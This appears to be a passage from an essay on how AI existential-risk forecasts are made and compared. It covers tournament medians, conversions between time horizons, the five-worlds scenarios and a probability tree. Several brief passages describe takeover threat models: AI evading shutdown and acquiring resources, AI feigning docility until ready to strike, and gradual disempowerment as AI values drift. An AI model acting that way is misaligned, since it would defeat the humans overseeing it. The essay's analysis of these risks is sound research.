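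Different expectations about the speed of AI progress do not seem to fully explain the disagreement, because the groups remained far apart when they assumed fast progress. The institute asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The worried group thought this 43% likely and the sceptics 2%. Assuming such growth, the median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 26% in the worried group and 0.5% among the sceptics, a 52-fold difference. The test is imperfect because the worried group was split over whether explosive growth would be a bad sign or evidence that people could control powerful AI.

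The two groups also disagreed widely when the question did not require extinction. The worried forecasters gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%. Their disagreement is therefore only partly about whether a few people would survive. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would tend to develop goals that required killing people, and they expected society to respond well to early signs of danger.

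The two groups' underlying disagreement is about which claim needs defending. Sceptics thought extinction would require a long series of events to go wrong, while the worried group thought survival would require many things to go right once machines were smarter than people. Asking about a longer period doesn't settle which group is reasoning correctly.

### How much weight a thousand-year forecast can bear

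Each group had only 11 people, so one or two different recruits could have moved either median. The medians were similar, but the 70% chance the sceptics gave of avoiding all six outcomes was higher than at least three-quarters of the worried group's answers.

The outcomes become vague over a thousand years. The wellbeing threshold relies on surveys of how people rate their lives, and nobody knows whether those ratings will mean the same thing in 3023. The definition of extinction excludes the case where all humans choose to become digital, but it doesn't specify whether the population has "halved" if 60% do.

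Participants who knew little may also have answered near the middle of the scale or, as in the AI Impacts survey, spread their probability over the options on offer. This can make two groups appear to agree when neither has much of a view. The worried group shows little sign of having done this, since it gave only 4% to the nine centuries after 2100. The sceptics gave those centuries 32%, without which their total would be far below the worried group's. One sceptic called such long-term forecasts "very unreliable", and sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments about the distant future, so by their own standards the answers that create the agreement deserve the least trust.

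Drift can't explain the whole result, because the sceptics had already given 7.6% to the period before 2100. The institute could measure drift by asking some people about 300 years and others about 3,000. If the answers were nearly the same, they would be weak evidence about either period.

### Questions that could change minds by 2030

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas for short-term "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. They turned 37 of them into forecasting questions. For each one, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their risk of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. Write C for a yes and U for the catastrophe. A consistent forecaster must satisfy

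P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C).

A forecaster's current probability limits how far they can expect it to move. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to news that would raise it to 1%, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%. A good crux therefore needs both a reasonable chance of a yes and a large effect on the forecast.

The table shows some of the highest-ranked questions, followed by a weak one for comparison. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Each cell again gives the worried group's median first. The starting points were 25% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

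| Question, with a deadline around 2030 | Chance of a yes | Risk by 2100 after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% and 1% | 25% and 1% |
| The tournament's superforecasters put the risk at 5% or more | 30% and 5% | 28% and 1% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% and 20% | 25% and 0.75% |
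| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% and 3% | 6% and 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% and 2% | 40% and 0.2% |
| AI solves one of several famous open mathematical problems | 10% and 20% | 20% and 0.12% |

Each side would change its forecasts most in response to people it already trusts. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast. Many developments that feature in public debate, such as faster US economic growth or mandatory testing of AI models, wouldn't lead the median forecaster on either side to change their forecast.

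The METR question would narrow the gap between the groups more than any other question, but only by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with one sceptic and one worried forecaster, whose expected gap shrinks from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from a "no", which would reassure the worried group. A "yes" would leave this pair further apart, because it would raise the worried forecaster's estimate by almost 8 points and the sceptic's by only 0.02.

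People may not change their forecasts in the way they predict. When members of the worried group spent about ten minutes on whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, their median estimate of the risk if it did was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, so a yes would now lower their forecast instead of raising it. Several of them also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy responses.

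None of these questions can resolve as "no" before the deadline, although some could resolve as "yes" earlier. The two questions about superforecasters' views depend on what the superforecasters say in 2030, so neither has resolved. The METR question resolves as "yes" only if an evaluator finds all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation, so one escape from a test environment wouldn't be enough.

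Christiano and Nate Soares are among the five alignment researchers. In 2026 Christiano put the chance of a loss of control within three years at 15%, which does not suggest that he has halved his estimate. But the question is about existential catastrophe by 2100, and he has published no figure for that.

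## Risk per decade, risk per century and risk over all time

The best-known forecast for a whole century is in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next 100 years at 1 in 10. Ord also estimated the risk at 1 in 30 for pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, and about 1 in 6 for all causes combined.

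In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord left these numbers unchanged. He had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of 10, and none of the risks had shifted enough to change his estimates. On AI, he thought the shift from game-playing agents to language models had mixed effects, the race between big technology companies was bad, and the new interest from governments was good. He saw no clear overall direction in the risk from AI.

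Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, gave about a 5% chance that misaligned AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get this figure, and would have added one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't fit them. He was very uncertain about the figure, with a low estimate of 0.1% and a high one of 40%. He has since raised it, and AI Impacts' list puts his estimate at more than 10% for the same outcome and date.

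One reader objected that an estimate of 5% by 2070 meant being 95% sure that no such disaster would happen by then, which seemed far too confident. In the exchange that followed, almost every figure had a different deadline. The reader believed that more than 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk above 10%, but that was for a catastrophe at any time. Carlsmith cited one survey with a median of 5% and no date, and another with 5% by 2100. He also cited Ord's estimate as "10% by 2100", although Ord's hundred-year period ends in 2120.

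A reader of King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* also remembered Ord's deadline as 2100. Another reader thought that most discussions of p(doom) now look ten years ahead or less. News coverage has also shifted toward shorter horizons. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, a phrase that gives a time frame but doesn't specify the probability.

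### Converting from one period to another

The simplest conversion assumes that the risk is the same in every period. Call it r, the chance of a catastrophe in one period given that none has happened before. Humanity gets through one period with probability 1 − r, and through n periods with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The cumulative risk R is therefore

R = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ,

and the risk per period is

r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n).

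Ord's 10% a century is equivalent to 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%, a decade. Over a thousand years, the same rate gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Dividing 10% by ten gives almost the same answer for a decade, because adding small risks together gives nearly the right total. This doesn't work for large risks. At 20% a decade, adding up the risk over the 7.4 decades from 2026 to 2100 would give an impossible 148%, while the formula gives 1 − 0.8^7.4, or about 81%.

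| Estimate, if the risk is constant | Per decade | Per century | Over a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith in 2021: 5% by 2070 | 1.04% | 9.9% | 65% |
| Ord in 2020: 10% in 100 years | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
| Carlsmith's revised minimum: 10% by 2070, counted from 2021 | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
| Hinton in September 2026: 10% in ten years | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |

On this assumption, Carlsmith's original 5% is the same estimate as Ord's 10%. His revised figure is about twice as high as Ord's, although the two percentages look equal. Misremembering Ord's deadline as 2100 causes a smaller error, since 10% in 100 years corresponds to 8% in 80. None of these differences is large compared with the uncertainty. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes, Ord meant his numbers only to show "the right order of magnitude".

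The period also affects how easily people can judge a figure. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2025) reported the 2022 tournament's extinction forecasts as annual risks. A reader asked for totals to 2100 as well, because annual risks are harder to think about. Ord's 10% a century is about 0.1% a year, and few people can tell intuitively whether 0.1% or 0.3% is closer to the truth.

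### Why constant risk fits AI badly

A constant rate suits asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one century as in the next. But an AI takeover can't happen until somebody builds AI capable of it, and the danger may then pass within a few years because the systems turn out to be safe or people learn to control them.

Forecasters who give more than one deadline usually don't assume constant risk. In 2026 Paul Christiano put the chance of losing control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. A steady 4% a year would come to 11.5% over three years, so he must expect the risk to average about 6% a year in the second and third years.

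The tournament's three deadlines allow a similar calculation over a longer period. The next table converts its median forecasts of AI killing more than 10% of humanity into a risk per decade, given that no such catastrophe has already happened.

| Period | AI experts, per decade | Superforecasters, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 2.4% | 0.36% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1.5% | 0.28% |

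These rates are approximate because they come from medians. In both groups the rate rises steeply after 2030, then falls by only a fifth to a third. Extending the experts' rate for the 2020s to the end of the century would give about 3%, a quarter of their actual forecast of 12%.

Such a fall can come partly from uncertainty about the rate itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to carry a 20% risk every decade or no risk at all. The risk in the first decade is then 10%. If it stayed at 10% every decade, the total over a century would be 65%. But a 20% risk every decade adds up to 89% over a century, so this forecaster's total is half that, or about 45%, and it can never exceed 50% over any period. Each decade without a catastrophe is evidence that AI is safe, so the forecaster should keep lowering the rate, even though the danger stays constant in both possibilities.

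### When powerful AI arrives

A forecast of AI doom by a given year depends on when the forecaster expects powerful AI to arrive and how dangerous they expect it to be. Karim and Lena, two invented forecasters, both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2040 at 6%. Karim expects powerful AI soon and thinks it carries a 20% risk, while Lena expects it later and thinks the risk is 60%. In this simplified example, powerful AI can arrive only at the start of a decade, and any catastrophe follows within ten years.

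| Powerful AI arrives in | Karim: chance of arrival | Karim: total risk ten years later | Lena: chance of arrival | Lena: total risk ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| 2040 | 30% | 12% | 20% | 18% |
| 2050 | 15% | 15% | 30% | 36% |
| 2060 | 5% | 16% | 20% | 48% |
| Never | 20% | 16% | 20% | 48% |

Each row adds the chance of arrival multiplied by the danger. For example, Karim's risk for the 2040s is 30% × 20%, or 6 percentage points, added to the 6 from the 2030s. By 2070 Lena's total is three times his. Applying the formula for constant risk to their shared 6% a decade would give 35% by 2100, more than double Karim's actual figure and well below Lena's.

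Karim and Lena would also react differently to news about when powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in 2030, Karim would raise his estimate of the risk to 20% and Lena would raise hers to 60%. If it had not arrived by 2040, his estimate of the chance of an eventual catastrophe would fall from 16% to 14%, and hers from 48% to 47%.

Ord's 1 in 10 has the same structure. He gave a roughly 50% chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within the century. AI Impacts lists his estimate of a 20% chance that humanity would not stay in charge of its future if something more intelligent appeared, and 50% × 20% is 10%. Someone who keeps the 20% but now thinks arrival is 95% likely would put the risk at 19%, nearly double Ord's estimate, without thinking AI is any harder to control.

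One of King's readers proposed splitting p(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Another doubted this would help much, because doom happens at most once and so neither part can be checked against a track record. That objection is fair for the probability of doom given AGI, but the probability of AGI by a given date is easier to test, because forecasts of AI progress can be proved wrong within a few years, as many of the tournament's were.

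If all the danger comes soon after arrival, the split makes a deadline almost unnecessary. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts an essay in which Vitalik Buterin describes a scenario where people build superhuman AI by 2027 and the result by 2030 is either utopia or total annihilation. For someone who expects this pattern, the risk in the three years after arrival nearly equals the risk over all time, and Christiano's ten-year window would also include almost all of it.

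Other people expect the danger to last longer. Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, asked people who weren't very worried why they expected things to go well. Matthew Barnett answered that his p(doom) was in the single digits if doom meant AI suddenly taking over and quickly killing everyone, but higher for extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods.

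Barnett had earlier described how this could happen. AI gradually takes over all work, and people retire, keeping only nominal power. Most of the systems are at first content to serve them, but over time competition and cultural change alter the systems' values until they stop obeying. He thought this could take years or decades rather than centuries, because AI would speed up everything else too. A forecast that covered only the first five years after arrival could still miss it.

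Even a very high probability of extinction over all time may be a poor measure of the risk AI adds. Another contributor to the thread thought the gradual takeover he expected would probably end with no humans left, but that the world's present course would probably end the same way. He thought AI would raise the risk in the near term, mainly by making existing dangers worse. On this view, he could put extinction close to certain with or without AI, and AI would mostly change how soon it comes.

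### Vitalik Buterin's figures

Buterin puts the probability of doom at about 12% and the probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. One of Christiano's readers objected that these figures make extinction by 2050 at least 75% of the total risk. That leaves at most 3 percentage points for extinction after 2050 and for every disaster that people survive. If humanity were still alive in 2050, its chance of doom from then on would be at most 3% / 91%, or about 3.3%.

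Buterin's two estimates would be inconsistent if the risk were constant over time. A 9% risk over the 25 years from 2025 to 2050 would become 31% over a century and eventually approach 100%. For both estimates to hold, he would have to believe that nearly all the danger comes before 2050.

Buterin gave neither figure when Rob Wiblin asked him for his p(doom) on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. Wiblin recalled that the year before, Buterin had put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, "like extinction", at around 10%. Buterin said it had probably fallen to 8% or 9%. Neither mentioned a deadline. Wikipedia's list has put his estimate at 12% in some versions and about 10% in others. Since he may never have stated the two figures together, the 75% is best treated as an illustration.

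If he did hold both views, one possible explanation is that he expects powerful AI soon. In January 2025 the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist reported his view that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. The 12% might also cover only the risk up to a certain date, such as the end of the century. Or the figures might date from different years, in which case dividing one by the other mixes an old view with a new one.

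The two figures might also describe different outcomes. PauseAI once labelled Buterin's figure as the chance of an AI takeover. If AI-assisted terrorists could also cause extinction, some of the 9% might fall outside the 12%, and the 75% would no longer be a share of the 12%. A broader definition of doom makes the objection stronger. According to Bitcoinist, Buterin worries about the world falling into an "irreversible trap" as well as about its destruction, and on the podcast he took seriously the fear of an AI-powered world government nobody could escape. If that counts as doom, the remaining 3 points have to cover it as well as every extinction after 2050.

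His reasons for lowering his estimate in 2024 also affect short-term and long-term forecasts differently. Progress over the previous year had felt slower to him, so he thought it less likely that everything would go wrong within five years. Slower progress directly lowers a five-year forecast, but it lowers a forecast for all time only if powerful AI would be safer for arriving later, or if the slowdown makes it more likely that powerful AI never arrives. He also mentioned that the public now knew more about the risks and that companies showed some signs of caution, which could make a later arrival safer, though he wasn't convinced that caution explained the slowdown.

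### What later risk does to the value of safety now

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that how much humanity would gain from reducing the risk of catastrophe this century depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. He argues that if that later risk stays high, making one century safer does little for humanity's long-run prospects.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is

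v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

With Ord's total risk of 1 in 6, this is five centuries' worth of value. Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive it, it gains v for this century and can expect v(1 − r) / r from later ones, which adds up to v / r. The benefit of the cut is therefore

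(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v.

Halving this century's risk adds half a century's value, and removing it completely adds one century's value, whatever the size of r. When r is higher, a given percentage cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by more, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for about 60% of this century's risk, so removing only that part would add about 0.6 of a century's value.

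One century's value is still enormous, since it includes the lives of billions of people. Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because a vast future depends on it. People who make that claim often also believe that existential risk is very high. In his model, a higher risk in every century leaves less future to save.

The model assumes that later centuries are worth no more than this one. If each century were instead worth 10% more than the one before, with the risk still at 1 in 6, removing all of this century's risk would add two centuries' value at today's level instead of one. Growth of 20% a century would exactly offset the risk, and the expected value of the future would have no limit. Growth can't continue forever with finite resources, but a civilisation that spread to other stars might grow for a very long time.

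The usual reply is that risk won't stay high. On this view, humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to prevent that. Ord calls the state that should follow, in which risk is low and stays low, "existential security". If the risk in each later century is s, a cut this century is worth f × r × v / s. The table shows the benefit of removing all of this century's risk when r is 1 in 6.

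| Risk in each later century | Value added, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 167 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,667 |

Two people who agree on this century's risk can still disagree by a factor of 100 or more about the value of reducing it. That value also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If risk stays at 1 in 6 per century for ten centuries before falling to 1 in 1,000, the benefit drops from 167 centuries to about 33, because humanity would probably not survive the other nine dangerous centuries.

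Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far or so soon. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but growth also brings new dangerous technologies. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but an AI system able to take over the Earth could probably follow people into space. Some improvement is plausible, but the reply requires risk to fall by a factor of a hundred or a thousand and stay that low for tens of thousands of years.

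The danger from AI could plausibly fall that steeply if most of it comes in the years just after AI arrives, but other dangers would remain. If every risk except pandemics fell to zero after this century, and pandemics kept Ord's risk of 1 in 30 per century, removing all of this century's risk would add only five centuries' value. A stronger version of the reply is that well-aligned superintelligence would also protect people from pandemics and other threats. AI would then be both the largest danger in the time of perils and the way out of it, but the systems would have to stay aligned and in use for as long as the protection is needed.

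Ord expects the norms, treaties and institutions behind existential security to take decades to build. In his review of recent years, he was encouraged that the United Nations and several governments had started to take existential risk seriously. But he found that spending after Covid on defences against future pandemics was weak in the UK and weaker in the US, and that work on reducing nuclear arms had lost a funder that provided about 45% of its money.

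## Sets of scenarios that include good futures

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% gives the other 90% to everything from a golden age to a world much like today's. We can learn how they divide that 90% by asking them to assign probabilities to a set of scenarios, as AI Impacts did when it asked researchers about five outcomes. The scenarios must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

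With these sets, forecasters also assign a probability to middling futures. *Why I do not have bimodal prediction on future value* disputes forecasts in which the future has either almost none of its possible value or almost all of it. Its author expects something more like the present, a compromise between many groups and individuals. A person with this view could have the same p(doom) as someone who expects either utopia or ruin.

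Requiring the scenarios to add up to 100% also shows where probability goes when people change their minds, because anyone who lowers one figure has to raise others. *Varieties of doom* compares doom to an onion and complains that people who stop believing in one bad outcome merely shift their anxiety to another.

### Five worlds

The best-known set is in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. Their worlds differ in whether AI fizzles out and, if it doesn't, in whether civilisation recognisably continues and whether the result is good or bad for people.

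| World | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI fizzles, so the question doesn't arise | Progress soon stalls, perhaps because of cost, and AI disappoints much as nuclear power did |
| Futurama | Yes | AI matches the industrial revolution in importance, people still use it as a tool, and it does much more good than harm |
| AI-Dystopia | Yes | The technology is similar, but it brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite |
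| Singularia | No | Self-improving AI systems treat people as benevolent gods would and give them unlimited abundance |
| Paperclipalypse | No | Superintelligent AI systems, hostile or indifferent to people, cause human extinction |

Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities, but they explained why the probabilities matter for policy. They would use antitrust and open-science rules to spread AI more widely and keep Futurama from becoming AI-Dystopia. In Paperclipalypse, they thought anything short of draconian restrictions might be futile. Two people who both give Paperclipalypse a 15% probability could therefore want very different laws if only one of them thinks AI-Dystopia is likely.

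Forecasters have since assigned probabilities to Aaronson's five worlds. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks which world will exist by 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and *Which AI future will we get?* are play-money betting markets on the same worlds, but they resolve in 2150. The first Metaculus column in the table is from an earlier version of the Metaculus page.

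| World | Metaculus, 195 forecasters | Metaculus, 230 forecasters, mid-2025 | Manifold, "Which Scott Aaronson AI world" | Manifold, "Which AI future" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 29.5% | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 30.8% | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 19.2% | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 12.8% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 7.7% | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

Later in 2025, when 245 people had made forecasts on Metaculus, the probabilities of the three most likely worlds had changed little. Futurama was at 30.6%, AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19%.

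The probability of Paperclipalypse more than doubled between the two Metaculus columns, and the probabilities of the other worlds help explain why. The probability of Paperclipalypse is the product of the probabilities that AI doesn't fizzle, that civilisation then doesn't recognisably continue, and that the result is then bad.

Earlier: 70.5% × 29.1% × 37.6% ≈ 7.7%

Mid-2025: 88.3% × 41.3% × 45.2% ≈ 16.5%

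The first two factors together rose by 78%, and the last by only 20%. So the forecasters mainly became more confident that AI would transform the world. Their view of how people would fare in that world changed less. This reading is rough because new forecasters had joined and a group's combined figures may not match any member's beliefs.

The two Manifold markets give nearly the same probability, 45% and 49%, to civilisation not recognisably continuing. They differ on the chance of Paperclipalypse if it doesn't continue, which is 7% / 45%, or about 16%, in one market and 30% / 49%, or about 61%, in the other. The prices may date from different times, and traders have little reason to correct the gap when the markets pay out in 2150. The creator of the second market calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market.

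### Futures that don't fit

Suppose AI systems govern the world permanently, and everyone is rich and healthy but has no power. This future belongs in Singularia, the most utopian world, if the systems provide abundance and transform civilisation. A person who counts permanent disempowerment as doom would therefore count this Singularia future as doom. If every Singularia future leaves people without power, that person's p(doom) on the mid-2025 Metaculus figures would be 16.5% + 20%, or 36.5%, before counting any of AI-Dystopia.

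If power passes to AI gradually and daily life stays recognisable, the same prosperous future doesn't clearly fit any of the scenarios. It doesn't fit Futurama, where AI remains a tool, or AI-Dystopia, where life gets markedly worse.

Readers and traders found other awkward cases. One reader of Aaronson and Barak pointed out that AI might care about people just enough to keep them alive, drugged in tiny cages. That wouldn't be Singularia, but it wouldn't be extinction either. A trader on Manifold asked whether it would count as AI-Fizzle if a world war stopped AI development. If so, a nuclear war over AI would fall under the scenario where AI has little effect for good or ill. Another trader asked what happens if there are several godlike AI systems and only some are benevolent.

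A judge who must choose a scenario by a deadline may also choose the wrong one. In Paperclipalypse, AI systems may pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to strike, so a judge in 2050 could sincerely choose Futurama a year before everyone dies. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines that scenario as one in which transformative AI is never created. If such AI arrived in 2060, the world would not fit that definition, although a judge in 2050 might well have chosen AI-Fizzle.

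The borders between some scenarios depend on taste. Aaronson and Barak accept that people could disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, just as people disagree about whether modern capitalism is a success. When the physicist John Preskill asked where cyborgs belonged, Aaronson answered that it depended on whether you think life as a cyborg is heaven, hell or neither. He also agreed that a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia.

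This doesn't refute the essay, which describes extreme cases and warns that the real future may be a mixture or something else entirely. It is a bigger problem for the forecasts, because their probabilities have to add up to 100%. The second Manifold market's rule is to choose the closest world if none fits, so its traders are partly betting on how its creator would classify a future that fits none of them.

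### A tree of routes to catastrophe

*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, 2026) presents a different structure, an online tree in which users enter their own probabilities. The team worked on it at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting research on AI safety. Users first choose a danger, such as existential catastrophe or the release of a bioweapon, and a timeframe, such as 30 years. They can also label their answers as their own impression or as a view that takes other considerations into account, which addresses one of Max Harms's complaints about p(doom).

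The tree has four branching points:

- Does AI make the danger more likely?
- If so, does most of the danger come from a single AI system or from several?
- If from one, does the system have an internal model of the danger? A simple missile-detection system with control over nuclear retaliation would not.
- If it does, does it expect the danger to occur?

At each point, the user divides 100% between two branches. At the end of each branch, the user gives the probability of the danger in that kind of world. The tool multiplies the probability of each kind of world by the probability of the danger in it, then adds up the results. Here is how it works for Marco, an invented user who wants to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe within 30 years.

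| Kind of world | Probability | Chance of catastrophe there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't make catastrophe more likely | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Several AI systems cause most of the danger | 60% × 50% = 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| One system, with no internal model of the danger | 60% × 50% × 20% = 6% | 5% | 0.3% |
| One system, with a model, that doesn't expect the danger | 60% × 50% × 80% × 50% = 12% | 10% | 1.2% |
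| One system, with a model, that expects the danger | 60% × 50% × 80% × 50% = 12% | 40% | 4.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.7% |

The tree also shows how much each answer matters. If Marco raised his estimate of the danger from several systems by 10 points, his total would rise by 3 points, because he gives that kind of world a 30% chance. Users can compare two sets of answers in the same way. In an example from Herrington and colleagues, two people put that danger at 10% and 15%. If the first adopted the second's figure, their total would rise by 2.2 points, less than half the 5-point gap between their estimates. Agreeing on one answer can also move two totals further apart, if a generally pessimistic person adopts the one estimate on which an optimist is gloomier.

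The team says the exercise revealed a scenario they had overlooked, in which powerful and otherwise aligned AI systems cause a catastrophe by mistake. While dividing up the possibilities, they noticed they had been assuming that dangerous AI systems would want the disaster. They now consider an accidental catastrophe significantly more likely than they did before. They compare people who dismiss this possibility to a chimpanzee who thinks a species clever enough to reach the Moon could never be foolish enough to cause climate change.

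Good futures get much less attention than bad ones. The second post in the series, also called *We made a map of the doom debate*, discusses every AI-driven branch of its tree as a route to catastrophe. Marco's 90.3% chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore a single remainder that could include utopia, stagnation or a mild dystopia. The five worlds, unlike the tree, show what he expects if catastrophe is avoided.

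Some commenters also questioned the choice of branches. They thought it irrelevant whether an AI system has a model of the danger, and would have preferred questions about the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment or the chance of a treaty banning dangerous AI. The team replied that "AI" includes old-fashioned systems, and that a structure meant for everyone will contain some branches that mean little to some people.

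### How splitting a category changes the answer

Both formats assume that people's probabilities don't depend on how someone else has divided the possibilities. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain why they often do. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

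s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Describing A as a list of its parts brings more evidence to mind, so the parts together usually have more support than the single label.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%. When people instead judged the parts separately, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. These add up to 73%, 15 points more than the estimate for the whole category.

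How splitting affects a forecast of doom depends on which outcomes are split. Suppose "doom" has a support of 1 and "no doom" has 4, so the judged probability of doom is 1 / 5, or 20%. If splitting doom into several routes raises its support to 1.8, the probability becomes 1.8 / 5.8, or 31%. If splitting the good futures also raises their support by 80%, to 7.2, the probability of doom returns to 1.8 / 9, or 20%. Listing many disasters beside a single "everything else" should therefore raise estimates of doom. The five worlds are better balanced, with two good worlds, two bad ones and one in between.

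As with AI Impacts' five outcomes, the number of options may also affect people's estimates. One reader warned Aaronson and Barak that newcomers would assume 20% for each of the five worlds. Someone who instead answered 50% to each of the three questions behind the worlds would give AI-Fizzle 50% and the other four 12.5% each. Neither person has any information about AI, but the first person's probability of extinction is 60% higher than the second's.

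Answers on Metaculus also differ sharply between formats. Paperclipalypse, which involves human extinction, stood at 16.5% by 2050. But the median was 1% among the 44 people who answered *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, although that question covers 50 more years and allows for some survivors. A question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI also stood at 1% in 2026. The gap doesn't reliably measure the format's effect, because different people answered these questions and a minority of the 44 must have given very high answers, as their mean was 19.1%. But it is a reason not to treat 16.5% as the site's forecast of extinction.

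The AI Safety Camp tree partly avoids this problem. Its branch probabilities add up to 100%, and the total is a weighted average of the danger values at the ends of the branches, so adding branches doesn't automatically increase it. But picturing each route in detail could still lead users to enter higher danger values. The reset button also sets every value to 50%, which makes the total 50% before the user enters anything.

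### Branches that are really definitions

Splitting a forecast can also lead to more arguments about definitions. *Are we locked into P(doom)*, an essay by a participant in the same project, describes an early tree that started from "Dangerous AI occurs" and soon had more than a dozen branches. Each new split raised questions such as what counts as a goal or whether indifference to humans counts as misalignment.

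*Are we locked into P(doom)* sorts the claims in such trees into three kinds. Empirical claims, such as "nuclear weapons exist", are about the present, and people can check them. Conditional claims, such as AI exceeding human ability within a decade, are about the future. Definitional claims are concepts stated as facts, and the essay argues that nobody can meaningfully assign them a probability. Its example is the claim that sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals, which are goals it pursues as steps towards others.

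That example is only partly a matter of definition. If "sufficiently capable" meant "able to run a company without help", researchers could test whether such systems seek money or computing power. But if it means "capable enough to develop such goals", the claim is true by definition and its probability is 100%. Someone who answers 70% without knowing which definition is meant is mixing a forecast with a guess about wording.

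The essay's alternative drops the disputed threshold for irreversible harm and defines doom as a state in which AI makes dangerous conditions worse faster than society can correct them. The probability of doom is then the product of three others: that the conditions can change, that AI can change them, and that the damage outpaces correction. People must still decide which conditions are dangerous, and a society that falls behind for a year may catch up later. The multiplication is also correct only if the second and third probabilities each assume that the earlier statements are true.

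Users of Herrington and colleagues' published tree choose the danger themselves, which avoids some of these disputes. But the team says it has debated how to define the first split, between worlds where AI makes the danger more likely and worlds where it doesn't.

### Possible remedies

The simplest check is to ask for the total as well as the parts. Marco could write down his probability of existential catastrophe before he opens the tree. If he wrote 4% and the tree gives 9.7%, he has either remembered routes to catastrophe that he had neglected or overestimated the ones the tree lists, and he can look for the branch that explains the difference. The AI Safety Camp tool makes this easy because users can set a probability higher up the tree and switch between it and the calculated value.

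The comparison shows that the numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is better. Some evidence suggests that reconciling such numbers helps. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported that intelligence analysts were also susceptible to the effect of splitting categories. The analysts' estimates became much more accurate after the researchers adjusted them to add up correctly and then averaged them across analysts. However, that task had known right answers, unlike forecasts of AI doom.

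A "none of these" option would cover the caged survivors and the quarrelling gods, but people tend to assign it too little probability. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed some major branches, people moved only a small part of the missing probability to "all other problems". The camp team's experience is consistent with this result, since they had barely considered accidental catastrophe until they saw it as a branch.

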